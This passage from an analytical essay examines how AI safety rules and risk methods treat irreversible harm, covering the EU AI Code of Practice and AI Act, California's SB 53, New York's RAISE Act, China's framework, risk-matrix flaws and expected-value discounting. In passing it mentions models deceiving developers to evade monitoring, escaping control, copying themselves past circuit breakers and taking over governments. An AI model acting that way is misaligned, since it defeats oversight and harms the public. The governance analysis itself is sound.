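| Identification | A list of systemic risks | Cyberattack | Cyberattack; staff may note that it is impossible to reverse |
| Scenario | An account of how the harm could happen | Break-in, salt, a year of flushing | Break-in, salt, permanent loss |
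| Estimation | Probability and severity | Unlikely, high | Unlikely, high |
| Tier | A measurable level of model capability | Skill at attacking control systems | Skill at attacking control systems |
| Decision | A judgement on whether the risk is acceptable | Same judgement | Same judgement |

The difference can disappear at the estimation step. Measure 3.4 of the Code requires companies to estimate "the probability and severity of harm", and it accepts a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One of its examples is a matrix of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros. The Code does not set the period over which a company should count the damage. If a company with a severity band of €1 billion to €10 billion counts only the first year, both attacks fall in that band. If it assumes that the second attack costs the same every year, the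 total passes the top of the band in the sixth year. Either way of counting would comply, so the ranking can depend on an unstated choice of period.

The risk tiers don't distinguish reversible from irreversible harm either. Measure 4.1 requires companies to define measurable tiers by what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR based mainly on the Code, also defines its tiers by capability. Both attacks on the waterworks belong to the same tier because the same skill at breaking into control systems could lead to either outcome, and whether the aquifer recovers depends largely on the local geology.

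Defining tiers by capability makes sense because a developer can test a model's hacking skill before release, but can't test how salt will move through the rock under an unfamiliar city. Capability tiers therefore give a warning early enough to be useful. But if the tiers can't reflect whether harm is permanent, the company has to account for permanence when it sets the capability limits or the strength of the safeguards at each tier. The Code leaves both decisions to the company and does not require it to consider permanence separately in either.

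### How much room the Code leaves

The Code requires companies to take what they learned at the identification stage into account when they estimate a risk, and again when they decide whether it is acceptable. A company that recorded a harm as irreversible and then ignored the fact would be in a weak position. This gives some support to the argument that severity already covers permanence, and that any competent assessor would rate a lost aquifer as worse than a salty one. But the requirement does not specify how much weight to give permanence, and a regulator who saw only the final rating of "unlikely, high" could not tell whether the company had given it any.

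The Code also requires a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", and a company could reasonably argue that permanent harm calls for a wider margin. But the factors that the margin must reflect are all forms of uncertainty: the model may improve after testing, the tests may have underestimated it, and attackers may get around the safeguards. Based on those factors alone, two equally uncertain risks would get equal margins, even if people could recover from only one of them.

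The preamble recognises the precautionary principle, "particularly" for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The only stated consequence is that companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This could help them identify an unfamiliar, irreversible risk, but it does not change the test for accepting one. Another recital may even reduce the weight given to irreversibility. If the meaning of the appendix that defines "difficult or impossible to reverse" is in doubt, companies should interpret it in light of the AI Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

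So a conscientious company is free to treat permanent harm differently. It could even add recovery time to its tiers, because the Code allows "other suitable metrics" alongside capability. A less careful company could do none of this and still comply. Officials would probably have the best chance of catching the omission in the report that each company must send to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market, or shortly afterwards if the Office allows a delay. In that report, the company must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and explain the safety margins, so officials could ask how it had treated irreversible harms.

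The Code gives more practical help with irrevocable decisions. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A company can't recall weights that are already public. The Code's examples of safeguards include releasing a model in stages and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". This lets the company learn how people use the model before it decides whether to publish the weights. These safeguards are only examples, and a company can choose others.

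Irreversibility does change one of the Code's deadlines. A company that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has a limited time to report it:

- **Two days** for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- **Ten days** for a death
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

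Under the Code, the company would have two days to report the permanent loss of the aquifer and five to report the attack whose damage engineers could repair. But the company would have to know within two days that the salt would never flush out, which hydrologists might need months to establish. Companies should report when they reasonably suspect that their model caused a disruption, but the Code has no similar provision for suspecting that a disruption is irreversible. Its deadlines also aren't always shorter for irreversible harm, since companies have longer to report a death than the theft of a model.

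A company can also close an incident while the harm continues. The Code counts an incident as "resolved" once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the related risks. After the second attack, the company could meet this definition and file its final report while the city still had no aquifer.

### The EU AI Act

The Code's two-part estimate comes from Article 3(2) of the Act, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as the product-safety standards do. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition or the two places where the Act mentions reversibility most directly.

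One of these is Article 7, which concerns the Act's "high-risk" tier. That tier includes certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and migration. The Commission can add a new use in one of those areas if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. In judging this, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Of the laws and guidance discussed in this section, only this provision legally requires a regulator to consider reversibility when assigning something to a higher tier.

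The criterion has less effect than it first appears to, because the Commission must not treat an outcome as "easily corrigible or reversible" if it harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens at least one of these, so the harms that matter for the decision will all count as hard to reverse.

Suppose one AI system wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, and the authority restores it a month later with interest. Another wrongly leads to a refugee's deportation to a country where the refugee is killed. If both outcomes violate fundamental rights, neither counts as easily reversible. The condition stops anyone from dismissing a rights violation on the ground that the victim can appeal, but it also means the criterion can hardly distinguish a repairable violation from a permanent one. The Commission would have to distinguish them by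 another criterion, such as the intensity of the harm.

Another of the eleven criteria is whether EU law already gives people effective redress, not counting claims for damages. This fits Sunstein's point that money cannot replace some losses, although the criterion doesn't use the word "irreversible".

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even once the rules apply, Article 7 will not directly govern frontier models, which have their own chapter. The Act's definition of the systemic risk these models pose refers to their reach and their effects on public health, safety, rights and society, but does not mention reversibility.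 The acceptance test for high-risk systems, in Article 9, does not mention it either. It requires providers to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable".

The other provision is the definition of a serious incident, which has applied since February 2025. The Code's two-day deadline uses similar wording. The definition covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, so it excludes serious disruptions that people can reverse. OpenAI's fifth criterion uses "or" instead, and therefore includes sudden harms that people can remedy. If an AI error blacked out a region for a week and engineers then restored everything, the blackout would not qualify under the Act's infrastructure heading, although it would under others if someone died or property suffered serious damage. Irreversibility here narrows the definition and gives permanent harms no extra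 weight. The Act does not define "irreversible", which is awkward for infrastructure, since people can rebuild almost any power station or railway given enough time and money.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

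Both waterworks attacks pass the $1 billion mark in their first year, so the law treats both as catastrophic and makes no further distinction between them. It also counts fifty-one people who break bones and recover within the year the same as fifty-one who die.

Permanence can still matter when a year's damage is below the threshold. If the damage is only $300 million a year, the first attack stays well short of $1 billion, while the second passes it in the fourth year. SB 53 sets no time limit on the damage from an incident, so a developer could reasonably count those later years. In practice, some of the later loss would show up immediately. A farm that permanently loses its fresh water loses much of its sale price at once, because that price includes the value of future harvests. The dollar figure therefore reflects permanence fairly well when the lost thing has a market price. It leaves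 out most of the loss when a wetland or a collection of manuscripts is destroyed, and all of it when citizens permanently lose control of their government without deaths, injuries or property damage.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a weakness for irrevocable events, because the developer loses control of the weights on the day of the theft, possibly long before anyone is hurt. The EU Code is stricter, requiring developers to report a serious breach within five days whether or not anyone has been injured. SB 53 does require a report before any harm occurs if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Like Anthropic's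 sabotage threshold, this rule covers an increase in risk before any disaster, but SB 53 does not require the increase to be irreversible.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including SB 53's threshold of 50 people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California, but the two waterworks attacks would still fall in the same category. The original bill also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this prohibition, which was the more useful provision for irreversible harm because it applied before release.

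These thresholds determine which risks a developer must address, so it would be unfair to expect them to rank those risks. A court can check a count of deaths or dollars, whereas a test based on permanence would be open to the disputes over timescale and substitutes described earlier. Neither law stops a developer from giving permanent harm more weight in its own framework, though OpenAI did not do so in the framework it wrote partly to meet California's rules.

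### China's five risk levels

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closest to a conventional set of risk tiers. Its levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released the framework in September 2025. It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn it into technical standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

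The level depends on how intelligent the AI is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. None of these factors describes what happens afterwards. The two attacks involve the same agent at the same waterworks, so they would get the same level. A regulator could reply that the second factor covers permanence indirectly, because uses of AI in water supply deserve a high level when the damage might last. A high level would protect the aquifer better, but it would apply to both attacks.

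The scheme is still open to change, because its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. For example, a water regulator could reserve the top level for damage that lasts longer than a generation. Ten days after the release, the standards committee behind the framework invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks. With five levels, such a standard could rank a permanent loss above a repairable one, which California's single threshold can't do once both harms have passed it.

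The framework's safeguards address reversibility more than its grading factors do. They include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a principle that humans should keep the final say at critical stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also lists mechanisms for returning to an earlier version of a model. These measures let people reverse decisions about the AI, but they can't repair harm it has already done. At the waterworks, a circuit breaker might stop the agent before it reached the last pump, but it would not remove any salt. A circuit breaker is better suited to a loss of control over the AI itself, because using it restores that control unless the model has already copied itself somewhere the breaker doesn't reach.

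For weapons, the framework recommends excluding sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. This suits irreversible harm, because no one can take back what a terrorist group has learned from a model. The framework is weaker on models with openly published weights, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. It warns that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but the countermeasure it proposes is better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call the proposed measures for open models "unsatisfying". Such assessments might persuade a developer not to publish a future model, but they can't recall weights that are already public.

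## How risk matrices rank risks and where they go wrong

Measure 3.4 of the EU Code lets AI developers report their risk estimates in a matrix. The format itself can introduce errors, so an assessor who knows every probability and loss exactly can still rank the risks wrongly. The problem is worst when the most severe harms are also the rarest, as permanent catastrophes usually are.

### Building and reading a matrix

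The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lets probability and severity bands be defined by words alone, by rough descriptions such as "a single death", or by numerical ranges such as one to ten deaths. Experts place a risk in a cell and then read off a score, a label such as "high", or an expected number of deaths per year.

Most designers also colour the cells. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green generally means a risk is tolerable and red means it is not. Yellow means the organisation should reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable before deciding. Good practice is to treat the colours as indicators, though people often present them as fixed rules.

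Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a matrix from the US Army:

| | Negligible (1) | Marginal (2) | Serious (3) | Catastrophic (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain (5)** | 2.6 yellow | 3.2 orange | 3.8 red | 4.4 red |
| **Highly likely (4)** | 2.2 green | 2.8 yellow | 3.4 orange | 4.0 red |
| **Likely (3)** | 1.8 green | 2.4 yellow | 3.0 orange | 3.6 orange |
| **Unlikely (2)** | 1.4 green | 2.0 green | 2.6 yellow | 3.2 orange |
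| **Almost never (1)** | 1.0 green | 1.6 green | 2.2 green | 2.8 yellow |

Each score is 0.4 times the probability number plus 0.6 times the severity number. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, the same as a marginal harm that is highly likely. Wall could find no explanation for the numbers or the weights.

### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox compared matrix ratings with the quantities they represent. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%, a problem he calls poor resolution.

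One cause is range compression, which means that very different risks get the same rating. If a cell covers probabilities of 1% to 10% and losses of $1 million to $10 million, the expected loss could be anything from $10,000 to $1 million.

A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, an error known as ranking reversal. This happens because risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve (if the probability halves, the loss has to double), and the straight borders of rectangular cells can't follow that curve exactly.

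Cox therefore asked what a matrix would need to do to be at least roughly consistent with expected loss. A blog post from 2009, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the three conditions:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category.
- **Betweenness.** A small rise in probability and severity cannot move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
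- **Consistent colouring.** As far as possible, risks of equal size get the same colour, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Cox proved that in any matrix that meets these conditions, every cell in the lowest-probability row and the lowest-severity column must be green. In a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only the cell for the highest probability and highest severity can be red, and the other three cells must be yellow.

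This is a problem for assessing rare catastrophes, which get the lowest rating however severe they are. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the designer divides them into equal thirds. A 30% chance of the worst possible loss has an expected loss of 0.3 but falls in a green cell, while a 40% chance of a loss of 0.4 has an expected loss of only 0.16 but falls in a yellow one. The small matrix for the attacks on an archive avoids this problem because it rates rare catastrophes "medium". However, it fails the betweenness condition, because a slight rise on both scales could move a risk from "possible, minor" (low) to "likely, serious" (high).

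### When the worst harms are the rarest

Cox's most striking example uses a two-by-two matrix that splits both scales at 0.5. A risk is high if both numbers are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that more severe harms are less likely, so that probability = 0.75 − consequence. Writing c for the consequence, the expected loss is c × (0.75 − c). Some risks on this line are:

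| Consequence | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

No risk on the line is high, because the two numbers for a high risk add up to at least 1. Every medium risk on the line has an expected loss of at most 0.125, and every low risk has one between 0.125 and 0.141. So whenever the matrix ranks one of these risks above another, it ranks them in the wrong order, except when both have an expected loss of exactly 0.125.

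If the consequences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, two randomly chosen risks get different ratings 44% of the time. Someone who followed the matrix and tossed a coin for ties would pick the larger risk in only 28% of pairs. Tossing a coin for every pair would be right half the time, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these.

Permanent catastrophes tend to fit this pattern, partly because the permanent version of a disaster is worse than the disaster itself and can't be more likely. For example, there might be a 2% chance that an AI model escapes its developer's control, but only a 0.1% chance that it escapes and nobody ever regains control. Safety work also strengthens the pattern. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect severe harms to be rarer in many of the situations where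 people use matrices, because risk management has already made the serious hazards less frequent.

In Cox's example, the matrix ranks rare, severe harms above moderate harms with larger expected losses, so if anything the example shows matrices giving catastrophes too much weight, not too little. The direction of the error depends on how quickly severity grows as probability falls.

If each of five harms is ten times rarer than the last but 100 times worse, the expected loss rises tenfold at each step. An assessor who numbers the probability bands from 5 down to 1 and the severity bands from 1 up to 5, then multiplies them, gets scores of 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The rarest harm ties with the most common one, although its expected loss is 10,000 times larger. Permanent harms are more likely to follow this pattern than Cox's straight line, because their losses keep accumulating.

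### How matrices perform in practice

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for such errors in petroleum engineering. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a trade-journal summary of their paper, reports that they found 527 papers in an industry database. They kept those published in 2000 or later that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, then removed repeated examples, which left 30. Most of these had inconsistent colours, with some red cells standing for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

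Five of the 30 papers numbered their bands in descending order, so that 1 meant the most probable or most severe. The rest used ascending numbers. The direction of the numbering can change how risks rank when a matrix scores them by multiplying probability by severity. Suppose a matrix has five bands on each scale. With ascending numbers, a rare catastrophe (probability 1, severity 5) scores 5 and a more ordinary harm (probability 3, severity 2) scores 6, so the ordinary harm has priority. With descending numbers, the same catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the ordinary harm scores 3 × 4 = 12. The catastrophe now has priority, because a lower score means a larger risk.

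Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the widths of the bands and found that a small change could reorder the risks. None of the 30 papers gave enough numbers for them to measure how far each matrix distorted the differences between risks. They also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their review of how engineers in one industry design matrices doesn't show how often a bad matrix led to a bad decision.

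Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, including HIV and hepatitis B. They took frequencies from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996 and gave each infection a severity score between 10 and 100,000. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Even so, the matrix made no reversals among the twelve. It did produce range compression, since its low category included expected harms from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

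A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical risks, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5. It rated TT virus, a common infection of very low severity, as low even though its estimated risk was 10. The researchers concluded that Cox's problem is real but its practical scope was limited in this case. That seems fair, although they tested only twelve infections and none reached the high or very high categories.

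The study also shows how much the ranking depends on the severity scores. HIV's severity score was 10,000 times that of TT virus, but TT virus was 300,000 times as common among donors, so multiplying severity by prevalence made TT virus the larger risk by a factor of 30. If the researchers had given HIV, a lifelong and often fatal infection, a score 100 times higher, it would have ranked above TT virus.

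Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people read it correctly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. The researchers modelled their matrices on the UK National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of threats to the country, whose probability bands grow fivefold at each step. Participants compared flood risks, for example by judging which of two risks a local government had reduced more.

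In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly. People who read a short paragraph instead answered 7.2 correctly, a difference that could have been due to chance. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner answered 7.75 correctly, a statistically significant improvement on the text.

In the second experiment, changing the labels had a much larger effect. People who saw bands numbered 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. Perhaps people forget how fast the scale grows when the labels don't show it. That would matter most at the top of the scale, where a single step covers the largest differences. The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, so professional risk managers might do better.

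The matrix's colours may also bias decisions. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group that ran these experiments, reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. A developer with the same bias might spend money moving a moderate risk from yellow to green when the same money could have reduced a catastrophic risk by more but left it red.

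### What the table leaves out about permanent harm

Severity scales often end in a band with no upper limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five severity levels, the highest of which, "catastrophic", covered any outcome with more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. That level includes human extinction, but also a hurricane severe enough to cause that much damage, after which people can rebuild. The experts gave the top level substantial probability, but the scale can't show how much of it they assigned to outcomes from which humanity would never recover. JPT gives an example from the oil industry, a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million and so also includes a $50 billion loss, about what BP lost after its Macondo well blew out.

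An open-ended band also makes Cox's conditions impossible to meet. The cell for the rarest and most severe harms includes risks with almost no expected loss and, because severity has no upper limit, risks with an enormous expected loss. Neither green nor red is right for all of them.

Suppose two AI disasters are equally unlikely and both belong in the top severity band. In one, an engineered virus kills two million people before a vaccine ends the epidemic. In the other, AI systems permanently take control of the world's governments and armies. A risk matrix gives both disasters the same priority, even though people can investigate what went wrong after the epidemic, restrict the technology and try something else if that fails, and can do none of this after the takeover.

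If the severity scale had room, a careful assessor could count how long the harm lasts as part of its severity, but the lost choices and lessons would be harder to include.

Wall argues that matrices also leave out preferences. Kaplan and Garrick list three elements of risk, and Wall adds a fourth, how the decision-maker feels about the consequence. Someone who would give up a great deal to avoid a permanent loss should colour the cells differently from someone who would not. Wall considers the colours meaningless if an analyst chooses them without asking the decision-maker about these preferences.

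Designers can include permanence in the definitions of a matrix's severity bands. Vatanpour and colleagues adapted their severity criteria from the UK's National Health Service, whose top band covers death, "multiple permanent injuries or irreversible health effects", and harm to a large number of patients. This wording stops anyone from rating a permanent disability as moderate. But one death and a hundred deaths fall in the same band, so it doesn't separate larger permanent harms from smaller ones.

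### The case for keeping matrices

The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. But Talbot thinks Cox's criticisms apply to badly designed matrices, and points out that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. That is correct, but larger grids have the same weakness. The five harms that scored 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 were on a five-by-five grid, the most common size in the petroleum industry.

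Matrices have some value for communication. Vatanpour and colleagues think that building one can get staff to discuss what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, as long as the result only informs the decision. The reader experiments offer modest support. In the second one, people given either kind of matrix scored about 14 out of 24 on a combined test of basic and harder questions, compared with 12.9 for people given text.

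Matrices are also used for screening, to separate trivial risks from those that need proper study. This is reasonable for routine hazards, because an organisation that wrongly dismisses one will probably see some minor accidents and correct the rating. It is much less suitable for permanent catastrophes, where there may be no second chance to correct a mistake. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions rates everything in the lowest probability band green, so it screens out any catastrophe placed in that band. Experts may already have dismissed such risks before using the matrix. Wall cites research showing that people tend to treat probabilities below about 5% as zero.

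Defenders also say that a matrix is the only option when data are scarce. Wall replies that experts' direct guesses about probability and severity are unreliable, and that organisations should use the experts' knowledge to build a model instead. In Wall's example, geologists estimate how often earthquakes occur and how strong they are, engineers estimate the damage, and a simulation produces the range of possible costs over 20 years.

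This reply works well for earthquakes, which have a long record, but it is weaker for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that one AI risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios. It also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A simulation based on invented inputs may be no more accurate than a matrix, but it requires modellers to write down their inputs, including how long they expect the harm to last, so that others can challenge them.

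### Better bands and more levels

Many of these errors shrink if each band is ten times the size of the one below it. On this logarithmic scale, risks with equal expected losses lie along straight diagonals, and the assessor can add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. For the five harms that became ten times rarer and 100 times worse at each step, each step would lower the probability number by one and raise the severity number by two. The total would therefore rise by one each time, putting the harms in the right order.

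Reversals still occur with tenfold bands. Each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected losses, and a risk can rank above another that is up to ten times larger. That error is tolerable for many purposes and far smaller than one of 10,000 times. The benefit also depends on how the cells are coloured. Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic scales, but their low category still spanned a thousandfold range because one colour covered many cells.

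*Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors* (Baybutt, 2016) also treats reversal in matrices for industrial processes as a fault that designers can address. Better design seems to help readers too. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted the Cambridge group's matrix with growing cells.

Logarithmic bands can't separate harms within a top band that has no upper limit, so the scale also needs more levels. Ten tenfold bands would cover everything from a single death to the death of everyone alive. Extinction would then rank above an epidemic that kills two million people, but it would still share a band with a disaster that kills six billion and leaves two billion to rebuild. To separate these, the designer would have to define a level by whether anyone could recover, not by the number of deaths.

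Adding an "unrecoverable" level might also help assessors who hesitate to choose "catastrophic" when it is the highest level. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that people avoid the ends of a scale, and suggests that adding a more extreme level can sometimes counteract this.

The definition of the top severity level also has to account for harm to people outside the organisation. Talbot suggests defining catastrophe by what would destroy the organisation, such as a loss equal to its annual revenue. An AI company that followed this advice would give its own bankruptcy the same severity rating as human extinction.

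### A third score for recoverability

The most direct fix would be to also score each harm for irreversibility, from 1 if people can undo it within a week to 5 if nobody can ever undo it, and multiply this by the probability and severity scores.

Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for studying how a product could fail. Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

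Krisper objects that these scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so it is unclear what the product measures. Wolters Kluwer finds the same problem in example guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the multiplied scores imply that a "remote, hazardous" risk is twice as large as an "improbable, major" one.

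In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On scales of 1 to 4, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, while the plane scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency. Multiplying the scores gives 6 for the car and 4 for the plane, so the car ranks as the greater risk, even though the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car about 26.

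The third score does not correct such errors, and it can add new ones. A failure with a severity of 10 that occurs rarely (2) and is very easy to detect (1) has a risk priority number of 20. A failure that scores 3 on all three scales has a number of 27 and gets priority. Krisper asks whether a hazard is really less severe because people can detect it. For a permanent harm, the answer depends on when they detect it. Engineers who notice a cracked valve before it breaks can replace it, but if they notice only once the poison is in the groundwater, detection helps very little.

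Adding a recoverability score would create the same problems. If probability, severity and recoverability are each scored from 1 to 5 and multiplied, a permanent harm with the highest severity and lowest probability scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, less than a harm in the middle of every scale, which scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Permanence can never count for more than five times as much as a quick recovery. An almost certain harm that people can undo within a week scores 5 × 4 × 1 = 20, the same as an equally severe but permanent harm in the lowest probability band (1 × 4 × 5). The product would also count permanence twice if the severity score already reflected it.

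Logarithmic bands for recovery time would help with temporary harms, since the assessor could add one point for each tenfold increase. But a permanent harm has an infinite recovery time, so it would not fit in any band. The assessor would have to choose a finite number to stand for "forever", and that choice could decide the ranking.

Reporting recoverability beside the matrix would be safer than including it in the score. Decision-makers could then see which risks involved permanent harm, though they would still need a rule for how much weight to give permanence.

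## Whether expected value already counts permanent loss

Risk matrices are a poor test of the claim that severity already covers irreversibility, because they lose information by sorting risks into bands. A numerical expected-value score is a better test. It can count most of what makes permanent loss worse if it includes every year of the loss and everything the loss prevents later. Most of the AI risk models published in 2025 and 2026 have no separate input for how long a loss lasts or for what it prevents later.

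### Counting every year of a loss

Suppose a harm costs L per year for T years. Economists usually give a future cost less weight than a present one, and the discount rate, r, is the rate at which that weight falls with each year of delay. The value today of the whole loss is

L(1 − e^(−rT)) / r.

For a permanent loss, T is infinite, so e^(−rT) is zero and the formula becomes L/r. The table applies the formula to the archive whose loss costs researchers $10 million a year.

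| Discount rate | Locked for 1 year | Locked for 100 years | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.0 million | $1,000 million | No finite value |
| 1% | $9.95 million | $632 million | $1,000 million |
| 3% | $9.85 million | $317 million | $333 million |
| 7% | $9.66 million | $142.7 million | $142.9 million |

A score based on the first year's damage would put all three attacks at about $10 million. But at a 3% discount rate, the full loss from destroying the archive is about 34 times the loss from locking it for a year.

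Scoring only immediate damage can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose an attack as likely as the archive's destruction costs a hospital $50 million over one year and then ends. Its first-year damage is five times the archive's, but when all losses are counted and discounted at 3%, the attack costs $49 million and the archive's destruction costs $333 million. The archive remains the greater loss at any discount rate below about 22%, so the corrected ranking doesn't depend on a precise choice of r.

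In other comparisons, the ranking depends on the discount rate. A harm that costs $20 million a year for 30 years has a present value of about $518 million at a 1% discount rate and $396 million at 3%. The destroyed archive is the worse harm only at rates below about 2.3%. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the two harms could therefore rank them differently if they use different discount rates.

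A high discount rate also removes almost all the difference between a very long loss and a permanent one. At 7%, destroying the archive counts as only about $130,000 worse than locking it for a century. This will seem absurd to someone who thinks permanence matters in itself, but not to someone who accepts the 7% rate and cares only about the use people get from the archive.

The formula also assumes that the yearly loss stays constant. If the value of the lost manuscripts would have grown at a rate g, the permanent loss is L/(r − g). With r at 3% and g at 2%, the archive's loss rises from $333 million to $1 billion, and if g reaches r, the loss has no finite value. If people instead find substitutes and the yearly loss shrinks by 2% a year, the total falls to $200 million.

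### Discounting and extinction

Part of the discount rate may reflect the chance that nobody will be alive to bear the loss. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds extinction risk to a model by the economist Olivier Blanchard in which human mortality alone leads people to discount the future. In simple terms, a constant 1% annual risk of extinction adds one percentage point to r. If r was 1% before, the loss from destroying the archive falls from $1 billion to $500 million.

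The paradox in the title is that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. If humanity probably won't last long, a small improvement in its chances of survival protects a shorter expected future. But in the simple version, this applies only to small improvements. Eliminating the risk entirely becomes more valuable as the risk grows, because it removes the full discount that the risk had placed on the future.

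*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) counts extinction as a permanent loss of welfare and weighs it against the faster growth that advanced AI could bring. In its analysis, a planner acting for humanity would give up a lot to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not be cut to zero. That preference depends on there being a limit to how much better life can get. Without a limit, the gains from extreme abundance can outweigh the expected loss from extinction, although the planner would still give up a lot to reduce the risk.

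The deaths of people now alive can justify a strong response to extinction risk, even before counting the permanent part of the loss. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. This argument doesn't apply to a permanent loss that kills few people, such as the end of democratic government.

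### Repeated exposure to ruin

A risk that looks small in one decision can become large when people repeat the decision. If n independent releases each have a probability p of causing ruin (a loss that ends the whole enterprise), the probability that at least one causes ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 500 AI releases with a 0.1% chance each, that is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

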